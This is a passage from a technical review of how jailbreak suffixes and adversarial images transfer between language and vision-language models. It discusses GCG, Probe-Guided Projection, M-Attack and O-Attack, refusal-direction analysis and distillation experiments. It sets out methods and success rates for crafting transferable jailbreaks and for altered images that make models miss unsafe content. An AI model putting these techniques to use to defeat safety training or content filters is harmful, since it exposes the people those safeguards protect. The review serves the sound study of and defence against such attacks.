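| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.0 | 30.0 | 2.8 |
| Gemma 7B | 65.0 | 24.4 | 9.8 |
| Baichuan2 7B | 70.2 | 39.6 | 21.8 |

An attacker with access only to the public model succeeded between a third and just over half as often as one with direct access to the descendant. Single-task injections kept about the same share of their success between Qwen3-4B and larger models in the same family. Part of the loss came from prompts that failed on the public model itself, since Tan and colleagues counted a prompt only if it worked on both the public model and the descendant.

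Fine-tuning might have made the descendants more willing to comply with harmful requests, in which case some apparent transfers would have happened without any adversarial text. The last column is a rough check on this. Its suffixes clearly worked on Llama 2, but almost none worked on the descendants of Llama 2 13B, Llama 3 or Qwen2.5, so those descendants must still have refused most requests.

The same column gives some evidence on the experiment that Hofer and colleagues did not run. Adding Vicuna to the search raised the rate on descendants of Llama 2 7B from 24.4% to 40.2%, close to the rate for direct access, although other settings may have differed between the two searches. Vicuna-7B descends from the same base model, so the attacker was optimising against two relatives of the target. On most unrelated models, the pair of sources did worse than the target's own public model did, so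 extra sources may help mainly when they resemble the target.

The 0.6% rate is harder to reconcile with the idea that attacks transfer within a family. Llama 2 13B comes from the same developer and generation as Llama 2 7B, but the suffixes failed almost completely on the 13B model's descendants. The injections from Qwen3-4B did far better on larger Qwen3 models. Belonging to the same family evidently doesn't guarantee transfer, and a fine-tuned copy of a model is much more closely related to it than a version of another size.

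Tan and colleagues then designed an attack for this situation, called Probe-Guided Projection (PGP). The attacker fine-tunes several copies of the public model and records which jailbreaks still work on them. The attacker uses these records to learn which internal states of the public model are associated with jailbreaks that keep working, then searches for prompts that produce those states. For each target, Tan and colleagues developed the attack on the other four descendants of the same public model. PGP's average success rates ranged from 62.6% to 89.0%, and in all eight cases they were higher than GCG's with direct access to the descendants.

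PGP prompts also worked across families. In many pairings where the source and target models came from different developers, more than 60% of the prompts succeeded. Prompts from Llama 2 13B did worst, with an average success rate of about 37%. GCG strings therefore fail outside their family partly because GCG only lowers the loss on its source model, and a search designed for transfer can do much better. But every target here was an open model with 7 to 13 billion parameters, so the results don't show whether PGP prompts would work on a model like GPT-5.

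When Tan and colleagues followed the fine-tuning with preference optimisation, PGP's success rates fell by 5 to 13 percentage points, to between 54% and 76%.

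## Adversarial images carried between vision-language models

Attackers can also optimise images for chatbots that accept them. Published results on whether these images transfer to other models differ, as do the goals of the attacks. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tried to make models comply with requests they should refuse. Their images jailbroke every open model they were optimised on but hardly ever worked on another. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, only tried to change what a model recognised in a picture. They slightly altered pictures using public image encoders, and report that GPT-4o described the wrong scene 95% of the time.

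### How a picture reaches the language model

A vision-language model joins an image encoder to a language model. In the most common open design, the encoder turns the picture into vectors (lists of numbers), one for each small patch. A small network called the connector, or projector, converts these into vectors like the language model's token embeddings. The language model then processes them together with the user's text. Developers usually start from an existing encoder and language model and train the connector, often along with the language model, on pictures paired with text. A less common design, early fusion, uses a single tokeniser for pictures and text.

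Many open models use a version of CLIP as their image encoder. CLIP also has a text encoder, and the two are trained to give a picture and its caption similar vectors.

Unlike a token, a pixel can change slightly, by becoming a little brighter or darker, so an attacker can follow the gradient directly. If $x$ is the picture and $\delta$ the change to it, each step of the standard method is

$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\big(\delta - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{\delta}\,\ell),\; -\epsilon,\; \epsilon\big).$$

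This update moves every colour value by a small amount $\alpha$ in the direction that lowers the loss, and keeps the total change to each value within $\epsilon$. Because the steps are small, the gradient estimates the change in loss fairly accurately. GCG computes the loss for 512 candidates to change one token, whereas a single gradient can adjust all 786,432 colour values of a 512-by-512 picture.

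### Jailbreak images on more than 40 open models

Schaeffer and colleagues studied more than 40 open vision-language models, 18 of which they built themselves. The models combined different encoders and language models, and only some of the language models had had safety training. For each attack, they searched for one image that made the attacked models give harmful answers to many requests. They minimised a loss summed over all the requests and attacked models, as Zou and colleagues had done with suffixes.

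Attacks on 30 of the models, one at a time, all succeeded, usually in fewer than 500 steps. Each image also worked on requests not used in the optimisation. None of the images transferred to another model, even one with the same encoder or the same language model.

Optimising an image on several models at once did not help it transfer to other models. Schaeffer and colleagues optimised one image on each of three groups of eight models. Each image jailbroke every model in its group and none outside it. Jailbreaking eight models took about as many steps as jailbreaking one, which suggests that the extra models barely restricted the search.

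They suspect that an image offers too much freedom. There are about $10^{90}$ possible 20-token suffixes from a vocabulary of 32,000, but about $10^{1{,}900{,}000}$ possible 512-by-512 images. The search can therefore find an image that exploits the peculiarities of all eight models without relying on anything a ninth model would share.

Some transfer appeared when the shadow model and the target were nearly identical. Claude 3 Opus scored replies for how harmful and helpful they were. An image optimised on one model raised the score from about 15% to between 40% and 60% on three others that had the same starting weights but additional training data. The score on the model used to optimise the image was about 87.5%.

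Further training on the same data also weakened the attack. Schaeffer and colleagues optimised an image on a model trained for one pass over its data, then tested the image on later versions of that model. After three passes in total, the image raised the score only from about 30% to about 40%.

Some developers train the connector alone before training it together with the language model (two stages), while others train both together from the start (one stage). An image optimised on a one-stage model did not transfer at all to the two-stage version, although both had started from identical weights. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the connector is critical to transfer.

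The last experiment used nine such closely related models, with one set aside as the target and an image optimised on the other eight. The image worked almost as well on the target as an image could, unless the target was the two-stage model, where it still failed. This required unusually good shadow models, and an attacker facing a closed commercial model has nothing comparable. When the target was a version from the middle of training, for example, the shadow models included both earlier and later versions of the same model.

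Schaeffer and colleagues leave open the possibility that transferable jailbreak images exist, and say that optimising the images differently might have changed the result.

### Changing what the model sees

In an attack on image description, the attacker uses public encoders to optimise a change to one picture, so that its vector moves towards that of a second picture showing what the attacker wants the model to describe. In one example from *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), three commercial models describe an altered picture of a panda as a dog.

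The method of Li and colleagues, M-Attack, uses three versions of CLIP as its shadow models. If $f_m$ is the $m$-th encoder, $x$ the original picture and $x'$ the picture to imitate, it looks for

$$\hat{\delta} = \arg\max_{|\delta_i| \le \epsilon} \; \sum_{m} \cos\big(f_m(c(x+\delta)),\, f_m(c'(x'))\big),$$

where $c$ and $c'$ crop the pictures at random and enlarge the results, with new crops at every step. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The attack never uses a language model or a harmful request.

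Cropping makes the altered regions carry recognisable detail from the second picture. Without cropping, the search produced the closest match on the shadow encoders but the worst transfer. Liao and Sun had found something similar with text, where the suffix with the lowest loss was often not the one that worked.

Li and colleagues allowed each colour value to change by up to 16 of its 255 steps and tested 100 pictures. They used two kinds of scoring. In one, the commercial model described both the altered picture and the picture to imitate, and a language model rated how similar the descriptions were. In the other, GPT-4o checked the description of the altered picture for keywords that people had chosen, such as "kid, eating, cake". These are the success rates, in per cent:

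| Rule for success | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity above 0.3 | 95 | 78 | 29 |
| At least a quarter of the keywords | 82 | 75 | 31 |
| At least half of the keywords | 54 | 53 | 18 |
| All of the keywords | 13 | 11 | 3 |

The 95% rate therefore means that GPT-4o usually described something related to the second picture, not necessarily the whole scene. Chance resemblance cannot explain much of that rate, because an older attack passed the same similarity test only 2% of the time on GPT-4o. Success also depends on how much the attack may change the picture. With a limit of 4 steps instead of 16, the rates fell to 26% on GPT-4o, 11% on Gemini and 1% on Claude.

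In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested M-Attack on ten newer commercial models with a stricter similarity threshold of 0.5, and it averaged 36.2%. Their own method, O-Attack, averaged 77.1% with the same three encoders and the same limit on changes to the picture. O-Attack reached 77.2% on GPT-5.4 and 81.6% on Claude 4.6, so Claude's earlier resistance to M-Attack did not carry over to this attack.

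O-Attack makes three main changes. It matches the pictures at several late layers of each encoder, not just the last. It randomly switches off parts of the encoders during the search, so that the altered picture cannot depend on any one part. It penalises alterations that work much better on some encoders or crops than on others. All three changes discourage the search from relying on the quirks of a particular shadow model.

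Altered pictures affect question answering as well as captions. In tests by Nie, Zhang and colleagues, they reduced accuracy across six commercial models from 60.7% to 16.1%. More reasoning did not reliably help. On GPT-5.5, the attack succeeded 64% of the time with no reasoning and 70% with a high reasoning setting.

### Two different goals

Description attacks have an advantage over jailbreak images because any competent vision-language model describes a picture of a dog as a dog. The attacker only has to make the altered picture resemble a dog to the target's encoder, and the rest of the system can then work as its developer intended. No ordinary picture makes every competent model comply with a dangerous request. The attacker has to find an image that overcomes the refusal training of the shadow model's language model, and another model may not respond to that image in the same way.

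The searches also used different shadow models. Li and colleagues optimised on encoders alone. Schaeffer and colleagues optimised through the encoder, the connector and the language model together, so their jailbreak images could exploit details of all three.

An attacker can still defeat a safety measure by making a model misidentify what is in an image. Nie, Zhang and colleagues asked models to decide whether pictures contained sexual, violent, shocking or illegal content. Their alterations cut the share of unsafe pictures that GPT-5.5 detected from 76.3% to 9.1%, and the share that Claude Opus 4.8 detected from 65.7% to 1.0%. The attack only had to make a model mistake a violent scene for something like a decorated kitchen, without getting it to comply with a forbidden request.

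### Shared inputs and private representations

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, propose a general explanation for why only some attacks transfer. A data-space attack changes the input that every model receives, such as the text of a request, while a representation-space attack changes a model's internal numerical representation of that input. They argue that data-space attacks can transfer because models learn to do similar things with the same input, but that representation-space attacks usually fail to transfer because models store the same information in different ways.

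Their simplest case has two networks that give identical outputs. The first computes a representation $\phi(x)$ of the input and multiplies it by fixed weights $w$, so its output is $w \cdot \phi(x)$. The second stores the same representation in different coordinates. For an invertible matrix $Q$,

$$\tilde\phi(x) = Q^{-1}\phi(x), \qquad \tilde w = Q^{\top} w,$$

and the two changes cancel, since $\tilde w \cdot \tilde\phi(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$.

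Any change to the input affects both outputs equally. But if an attacker adds a vector $\delta$ to each network's representation, the first output changes by $w \cdot \delta$ and the second by $w \cdot Q\delta$. Suppose the representations have two coordinates, and the first network's answer is in the first coordinate while the second network's is in the second. Adding $(0.5, 0)$ to both representations raises the first network's output by 0.5 and leaves the second's unchanged.

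Real representations have thousands of coordinates, so accidental agreement is very unlikely. Suppose $Q$ is a random rotation, possibly with a reflection, and the attacker has chosen the best $\delta$ of a given length for the first network. The effect on the second network divided by the effect on the first is then the cosine of the angle between $w$ and $Qw$. With $H$ coordinates, the average absolute value of this ratio is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$. For $H = 4{,}096$ this is 1.2%, and half the time the effect is in the wrong direction. The probability that the second effect is at least a tenth as large as the first is below three in a billion.

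Gupta and colleagues assume that the networks respond identically to every input, including adversarial ones, so the perfect transfer of data-space attacks follows from that assumption. Real models trained separately agree only approximately, and the proof does not show why such models would make the same mistakes.

### Tests of the explanation

Gupta and colleagues first tested image classifiers. They trained ten networks of the same design from different random starting points and optimised changes that made a network mistake one class of picture for another. Pixel changes worked on the other networks about as well as on the attacked one, or slightly less well. Changes to internal layers mostly failed to transfer, though some at the first layer partly did, where the networks' representations may have diverged least.

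For language models they used soft prompts, which are sequences of vectors that the attacker optimises directly and inserts where token embeddings would go. The vectors need not match real tokens. Soft prompts that jailbroke one model rarely affected independently developed ones. However, the searches were unstable, and some soft prompts worked poorly even on the model they were optimised on, so the failed transfers are limited evidence.

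The soft prompts did transfer between 13 closely related models, made up of a small Llama 3 model and versions of it at different stages of fine-tuning on three datasets. These models' representations had an average cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independent models. This fits the theory well, although the related models also behave alike in other ways.

Gupta and colleagues tested text suffixes on 16 of the vision-language models from the suite in which jailbreak images had failed to transfer. They optimised the suffixes with GCG on two models at a time and tried them on the other 14. Success ranged from 0% to 100% and was often higher when the models shared a language model, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues had found that sharing one did not help images transfer. But the text test included no images, so it was in effect a test of transfer between language models,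 some of them closely related.

They then skipped the encoder and the connector, and directly optimised the vectors that the connector normally passes to the language model. These attacks transferred to other vision-language models, which supports the view that the encoder and the connector block the transfer of jailbreak images. This method is not practical against a closed target, because a user can upload a picture but cannot insert vectors inside the model.

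### Whether the explanation fits both sets of results

The theory needs an extra step before it applies to images. Pixels are part of a vision-language model's input, so a jailbreak image is a data-space attack by the definition above and should be able to transfer. Gupta and colleagues argue that text is the real input for the language model, and that an image acts more like a change to the model's internal state. This is consistent with the failure of jailbreak images to transfer, including between one-stage and two-stage models. But on its own it would also predict that description attacks fail to transfer, because they change pixels too.

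Both results make sense if transfer depends on whether the attack relies on something the models have learned in common. A picture altered to resemble a dog produces vectors close to those of real dogs, and every model has learned to interpret its own encoder's vectors for dogs, whatever coordinates it uses. A jailbreak image may produce vectors that no ordinary picture would, and nothing in training would lead different models to treat these alike. This explanation is an inference from the two sets of results, and neither group tested it directly.

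Nie, Zhang and colleagues offer some support for the part about description. They used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares whether two models place the same pictures close together or far apart, and found substantial similarity between the later layers of CLIP encoders and those of two open vision-language models. CKA ignores rotations, so two models can have a perfect score even when a vector that affects one has no effect when added to the other. Gupta and colleagues found CKA as high as 0.99 between some independent language models. This kind of similarity may be enough for a description attack, because the attacker only needs both models to place the altered picture near pictures of real dogs. But the measurements did not include any commercial models.

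Failed transfer is harder to explain in early-fusion models such as Chameleon, which have no separate connector that could cause it. Gupta and colleagues note that Rando and colleagues also failed to transfer jailbreak images between Chameleon models. Gupta's group suspects that these models also represent images differently, but did not test this.

*FORCE* (Lin, Paren and colleagues, 2025) points to another cause, the fragility of jailbreak images even on the model they were optimised on. Changing the weights of one open model by as little as 0.0002 could stop an image from working. As optimisation continued, the images also depended more on fine pixel patterns that carry little meaning. An optimisation method designed to avoid both problems raised the success rate on one open target, LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral, from 35.2% to 43.8% on a standard set of harmful requests. The gain is modest, so fragility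 is probably only part of the explanation.

Forcing the image to be simpler has helped more. Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, optimised an image on a single model, Qwen2-VL-7B. During the search they randomly moved, rotated and resized the image, and they penalised abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. They also rewarded replies with roughly the right meaning instead of one exact wording. Alongside the image, each request told the model to begin its reply with a set phrase. The table shows success rates on one set of harmful requests, in per cent:

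| Model | Text alone | Image without constraints | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B (shadow model) | 10.2 | 63.3 | 72.7 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 10.4 | 27.7 | 71.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.4 | 2.3 | 35.8 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 2.1 | 9.4 | 30.0 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral | 91.2 | 80.0 | 92.9 |

The image made a large difference on three of the four targets, including GLM, which comes from a different developer. LLaVA complied with nearly all the requests when it received the text alone, so its 92.9% provides almost no evidence about transfer. LLaVA's weakness also makes Lin and colleagues' results harder to interpret.

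The constrained images developed patterns that look like writing. Cui and colleagues suggest that these patterns transfer because vision-language models commonly learn to read text in pictures. If so, the constraints led the search to exploit an ability that the models share, as description attacks do from the start. The results also support Schaeffer and colleagues' suspicion that the search has too much freedom when images are unrestricted.

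Transfer to commercial models was much weaker. The attack's average success rate was 32% on three small models, GPT-4.1-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, compared with 20% for the requests without an attack. Cui and colleagues had removed the most harmful requests from this test. Judging by the percentages, about 50 appear to have remained. If so, the attack added only five to seven successes per model. They report no test of the text alone on these models, so some or all of the gain may have come from the instruction to begin with a set phrase.

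## Why some suffixes transfer

Two suffixes that work equally well on a shadow model can differ greatly in how often they work on a target. The simplest explanation comes from research on classifiers and concerns the gradients of the two models.

### Aligned gradients

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, studied attacks on classifiers of handwritten digits and Android apps. Let $g_S$ and $g_T$ be the gradients of the attacker's loss with respect to the input, on the shadow model and on the target. The attacker takes a step of length $\epsilon$ in the direction that lowers the shadow model's loss fastest, so the change to the input is $\delta = -\epsilon\, g_S / \lVert g_S \rVert$. For a small step, the target's loss changes by about

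$$g_T \cdot \delta \;=\; -\epsilon\,\frac{g_T \cdot g_S}{\lVert g_S \rVert} \;=\; -\epsilon\,\lVert g_T \rVert \cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. An attacker with the target's weights could have lowered the loss by $\epsilon\lVert g_T \rVert$, so the cosine is the fraction of the best possible effect that transfers. (Demontis and colleagues have the attacker raise the loss on the correct label, which only reverses the signs.)

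Suppose the target's gradient has length 2 and the attack succeeds once the target's loss has fallen by 0.6. With direct access, a step of length 0.3 is enough. A step of the same length computed on a shadow model lowers the target's loss by 0.48 if the cosine between the two models' gradients is 0.8, and by only 0.06 if it is 0.1. To succeed, the attacker would need a step of length 0.375 in the first case and 3 in the second.

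The length of $g_T$ depends only on the target. For a given cosine, a target whose loss changes steeply with its input is easier to attack from any shadow model.

Demontis and colleagues tested the formula on classifiers that told 8s from 9s. They trained the target and the shadow model on 5,900 images each, with none in common, and never queried the target. Attacks transferred better between models with better-aligned gradients. Simpler shadow models, meaning those trained with a stronger penalty on complexity, also did better on average, even with a fifth of the training data. The penalty makes the learned function smoother. On a more complex model, the search can produce an input that works only because of that model's training sample.

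Demontis and colleagues also ran attacks that tamper with a classifier's training data. Some of these did more damage when computed on a shadow model than when computed on the target itself. The formula rules this out, since a cosine can't exceed 1. They think a smoother shadow model can lead the search to a better solution than the target's own uneven loss would.

The formula fits text less well. A token swap is too large a step for the gradient to predict its effect reliably, so GCG computes the true loss of its candidates. GCG also makes hundreds of successive swaps, so the initial angle between the gradients is a poor predictor of where the search will end. The cosine may also be undefined. Image classifiers all take the same pixels as input, but two language models can have different vocabularies and embedding lengths, in which case their gradients have no common coordinates.

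Hofer and colleagues also found that GCG worked about as well on its shadow model when it used random swaps as when it used gradients. An explanation of transfer in text therefore has to concern what the finished suffix does inside a model, regardless of how the attacker found it.

### The refusal direction

Each layer of a language model represents each token as a long vector, called its activation. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for the part of this vector that controls refusal. They gave chat models 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the activations at the tokens between the end of the instruction and the start of the reply. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

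$$r = \operatorname{mean}(a_{\text{harmful}}) - \operatorname{mean}(a_{\text{harmless}}).$$

They computed this difference at every layer and at each of these tokens, then kept the one that controlled refusal best on further instructions.

To test whether the direction $r$ causes refusal, the researchers changed the activations of 13 open chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, while the models ran. Removing the component along $r$ from every activation largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests. Adding $r$ made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga might be dangerous.

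Removing the direction did not always remove refusal. After this edit, Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with 79.9% of a second set of harmful requests when it had no system prompt, but only 22.6% when it had its default one.

In later work summarised by *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for refusing from one for recognising harm. A jailbroken model may therefore still represent a request as harmful while complying with it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found distinct directions for them. The directions for safety refusals were closer to one another than to those for refusing tasks the model can't do. But steering a model along any of these directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing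 harmless ones.

### Ten thousand suffixes per model

Ball and colleagues used the refusal direction to study which suffixes transfer. They chose four open models: Qwen2.5-3B, Llama 3.2 1B, Vicuna-13B and Llama-2-7B-Chat. For each of 100 harmful requests, they ran GCG from 100 random seeds, which gave 10,000 suffixes per model. They then tried each suffix on the other 99 requests, for a total of 990,000 trials per model.

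A language model judged the replies. A research assistant checked 2,000 of its verdicts and disagreed with 27. Even if all 27 disagreements were about the 557 replies that the model had counted as jailbroken, about 95% of those 557 would be real jailbreaks.

Let $a$ be the activation at the end of a request and $a'$ the activation once the attacker has added a suffix. The push is the distance that the suffix moves the activation back along the refusal direction. The orthogonal shift is the size of the rest of the change. If $r$ has length 1, these are

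$$\text{push} = r\cdot a - r\cdot a', \qquad \text{shift} = \big\lVert (a'-a) - \big(r\cdot(a'-a)\big)\,r \big\rVert .$$

For example, suppose activations have only two coordinates and the refusal direction is $(1, 0)$:

| Input | Activation | Push | Orthogonal shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | (3, 1) | | |
| Request and suffix A | (1, 2) | 2 | 1 |
| Request and suffix B | (2.8, 5) | 0.2 | 4 |

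Suffix B changes the activation more, but leaves the refusal component almost as strong as before.

Ball and colleagues also measured refusal connectivity, which is the component along $r$ before the attacker adds anything (3 in this example). They also measured how similar in meaning the request used in the optimisation is to the one under attack.

Similarity in meaning explained only 0.0% to 4.8% of the variation in success (marginal $R^2$), depending on the model and the similarity measure. Adding the identity of the request and of the suffix raised this to between 61% and 79%. Some requests were vulnerable to many suffixes, and some suffixes worked on many requests, whatever the topic. A few suffixes failed on the request they were optimised for but worked on others.

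For PLeak, by contrast, the choice of shadow prompts mattered a lot. The difference may come from the attacker's goal. A model can refuse many kinds of forbidden request through the same internal signal, so one suffix can weaken all those refusals. But a suffix meant to extract secret prompts has to make the model reproduce a different text for each prompt.

Ball and colleagues then put the other three quantities into one logistic regression, which estimates how each changes the odds of success when the others are at their average. An increase of one standard deviation in a quantity with coefficient $\beta$ multiplies the odds by $e^{\beta}$. Estimates marked with an asterisk are not statistically significant.

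| | Qwen | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Llama 3.2 | Llama 3.2 to Qwen | Qwen to Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal connectivity | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18* | −1.26 | −1.64* |
| Push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 | 1.34 | −0.99* |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 1.59* |
| Marginal $R^2$ | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.04 |

The push was the strongest predictor of success within every model except Vicuna, where refusal connectivity was a stronger predictor. On Qwen, one extra standard deviation of push multiplies the odds of success by about 21, which raises the estimated chance of success for a typical request and suffix from 2.9% to 39%. On Llama 3.2, the same change raises it only from 0.14% to 0.41%, so even a suffix with an unusually strong push nearly always fails.

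The first two rows may describe a single effect. After the attacker adds a suffix, the component left along the refusal direction equals the refusal connectivity minus the push. If only this remainder mattered, refusal connectivity would have a negative coefficient and push a positive one, as they do within all four models. This would also help explain why refusal connectivity, when tested alone, predicted failure only on Vicuna, since a request that starts further along the direction can also be pushed back further.

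The orthogonal shift is harder to interpret because its effect changes sign between models. It combines movement in every direction except the refusal direction. Some of that movement could weaken refusal along the additional directions that later studies found, and some could garble the request.

### From one model to another

The last two columns of the regression cover transfer between models, with 9,900 trials in each direction. Suffixes from Llama 3.2 worked on Qwen more often than the reverse. Successful transfers from Qwen to Llama 3.2 were too rare for any estimate in that direction to be significant.

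Ball and colleagues describe this as better transfer from a more strongly aligned model to a less aligned one. But Qwen was the easiest of the four models to attack with its own suffixes, and Llama 3.2 was much harder. The difference between the targets could therefore explain the whole asymmetry, even if the two sources produced equally good suffixes. A comparison of the sources would test both sets of suffixes on a third model. Wang and colleagues made such a comparison and found Llama-2-Chat a better source than Mixtral. *Snare* (2026), a paper on defences, likewise reports that suffixes from Llama 3 8B transferred better than those from two other open models. Both results fit Wang and colleagues' suggestion that better-defended shadow models produce stronger suffixes, but each comparison covers only two or three sources.

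The push does not fully explain transfer between models either. Arditi and colleagues selected the refusal direction because it controls refusal, so a suffix that makes a model comply will usually reduce the component along it. The push is therefore how a suffix succeeds on a given model, but it doesn't explain why a string optimised on Llama 3.2 should have the same effect on Qwen. Ball and colleagues don't specify which model's activations they used for these two columns. If they measured the push on the target, an attacker facing a closed model couldn't use it to choose suffixes.

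*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* found, using 350 suffixes and 30 requests, that suffixes which worked on more requests also dominated the model's attention more. The pattern held even among attempts that ended in refusal, so it was not just a by-product of success. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks* (2025) also explains failed transfer in terms of attention. The added text draws the shadow model's focus away from the harmful words but does not have this effect on the target.

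### Increasing the push on purpose

A correlation between push and success could have a common cause, such as a search that happened to go well. Ball and colleagues therefore ran two experiments in which they tried to change the predictors.

In one experiment, Vicuna wrote ten rephrasings of each request, and the researchers compared the change in refusal connectivity with the change in success rate. Rephrasings closer to the refusal direction were harder to jailbreak, as expected, but the correlation was only −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2, so refusal connectivity accounted for about 0.6% and 3% of the variation. Rephrasing also changes much else about a request. For example, some rephrasings set it in a hypothetical scenario.

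In the other experiment, the researchers added a term to GCG's loss that rewarded suffixes for producing a larger push. They made 100 suffixes for each of 20 requests on Llama 3.2 and tried every suffix on all 20. At the best of six settings, the success rate rose from 1.38% to 2.14%. A term that rewarded the orthogonal shift raised it from 1.45% to 2.65%, in a test with only five suffixes per request.

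These are large relative gains on a low base. They are stronger evidence of cause than the regression, because the only planned difference was the term in the loss. But Ball and colleagues picked the best of six settings after seeing the results, which biases the comparison in favour of the altered search. The orthogonal shift gained only 24 extra successes in 2,000 trials, and a few unusually good suffixes could have produced most of them. At some settings the success rate fell below its starting level, to 0.93% for the push and 0.1% for the orthogonal shift. Perhaps weighting these terms heavily leaves too little weight on making the model begin the desired reply.

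Both experiments measured success on the model that the suffixes came from, so they didn't test whether increasing the push on a shadow model improves an attacker's results on a different target.

### Shared representations

In *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, Angell and colleagues (2025) directly compared 20 open models, which form 190 pairs, or 380 if each direction of transfer counts separately. They tried 33 jailbreak attacks, including role-play personas and requests written in cipher.

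Their measure of similarity, mutual nearest neighbours, uses only harmless prompts. For each prompt, they list the other prompts with the closest activations in each of the two models and count how many appear in both lists. If each list has ten prompts and four appear in both, the original prompt scores 0.4. The similarity of two models is the average score over all prompts, and it rarely exceeded 0.5. The measure ignores differences between the models' coordinates. These differences matter less for text attacks than for the representation-space attacks of Gupta and colleagues, because each model converts text into its own coordinates.

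Two factors predicted transfer: how similar the models were and how well the attack worked on the source model. Similarity is the same in both directions, so on its own it can't explain why suffixes transferred better from Llama 3.2 to Qwen than from Qwen to Llama 3.2. The attack's strength on the source model could help explain the difference, and so could Qwen's weakness as a target.

Personas transferred far more often than ciphers. Angell and colleagues argue that natural-language attacks rely on representations that models share, while ciphers depend on quirks of particular models. Ciphers might also transfer less often simply because a model that can't decode a cipher can't answer the request hidden in it.

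To test whether similarity causes transfer, researchers made some models more alike through distillation, training a student model on a teacher model's replies to 52,000 harmless instructions. They mixed in 5,120 of the student's own refusals of harmful requests to preserve its safeguards, and never sent the teacher a harmful request. They did this with three pairs: Llama 3.1 8B taught Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen2.5 7B taught Llama 3.2 3B, and Gemma 2 27B taught Qwen2.5 14B. Similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42 in the last pair and by 0.10 to 0.12 in the other two.

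After this training, jailbreaks that worked on the student transferred to its teacher more often than before. This held in all three pairs and at every threshold for success on the student. New suffixes optimised on the student with GCG also transferred more often. An attacker could use the same procedure against a commercial service by collecting its answers to ordinary questions.

It is also close to the test that Zou and colleagues proposed, and makes it more plausible that Vicuna's training on ChatGPT's replies helped its suffixes work on GPT-3.5. The failure of the Llama-2-7B-Chat imitation used by Meade and colleagues is consistent with this. That imitation was already closely related to the target because it started from the base version of Llama 2, and Angell and colleagues found that distillation within a family hardly changed the similarity.

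The experiment shows that distillation increases transfer between these pairs. It is weaker evidence that similar representations are the reason, because the student also learns to write like its teacher. A suffix that leads the student towards an answer in the teacher's style may work on the teacher because the teacher is already likely to give that answer. Another reason for doubt is that similarity rose sharply early in training and then levelled off, while transfer did not follow the same curve. Angell and colleagues suggest the curves differ because they measured similarity at a single layer, while transfer depends on the whole model. A useful control would be to train the student on the same number of replies from an unrelated model, then check whether transfer to the original teacher stays the same.

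### How much similarity is enough

Some evidence from closely related models supports this account. Tan and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from a public model's activations whether a jailbreak would also work on a fine-tuned version of that model that the probes had not seen. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, probes on roughly the fifteenth layer and later were right about 75% of the time. The public model's activations therefore contain some information about which jailbreaks will still work after fine-tuning.

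There are also signs that different jailbreaks work through the same mechanism. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, extracted a vector from the activations produced by one class of jailbreaks and used it to make unrelated classes less effective. If several models share such a mechanism, a suffix that triggers it in one is more likely to trigger it in another.

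Suffixes can fail to transfer even between closely related models. *Snare* tested models before and after defensive training with LoRA, a method that adds a small set of trainable weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Suffixes optimised on the original models worked well on those models but never on the defended versions, and almost none transferred in the other direction. The two versions share an architecture and most of their weights, and probably treat ordinary text much alike, although *Snare* did not test their similarity on harmless prompts. The training deliberately changed how the models respond to optimised suffixes, and a measure based on harmless prompts could easily miss that change.

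Angell and colleagues conclude that transfer comes from shared representations and not from incidental flaws in safety training, but their results allow for both. In the formula for classifiers, the effect on the target is the product of the target's sensitivity and its alignment with the shadow model. Suffixes may work in a similar way, in that similar representations could determine which attacks carry over and safety training could determine how many of those succeed. That would fit both the gains from distillation and the resistance that Meade and colleagues found in Llama 2 and Gemma.

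### Beyond small models and refusal

The optimised suffixes in these two studies came from small models. The largest model Ball and colleagues used was Vicuna-13B, and Angell and colleagues' largest student had 14 billion parameters, although their wider comparison included models with up to 70 billion. Neither group tested its suffixes on a closed commercial model. Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction in models with up to 72 billion parameters, so larger models can share the mechanism, but that doesn't guarantee that the same suffixes will trigger it. A commercial service may also place a separate filter in front of its model, and a suffix can't change the model's activations if the filter blocks the message first.

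An explanation based on refusal also doesn't directly cover prompt leaking. Many of the models PLeak attacked probably had no refusal to overcome, and pushing a model strongly away from refusal would not make it reproduce the right words.

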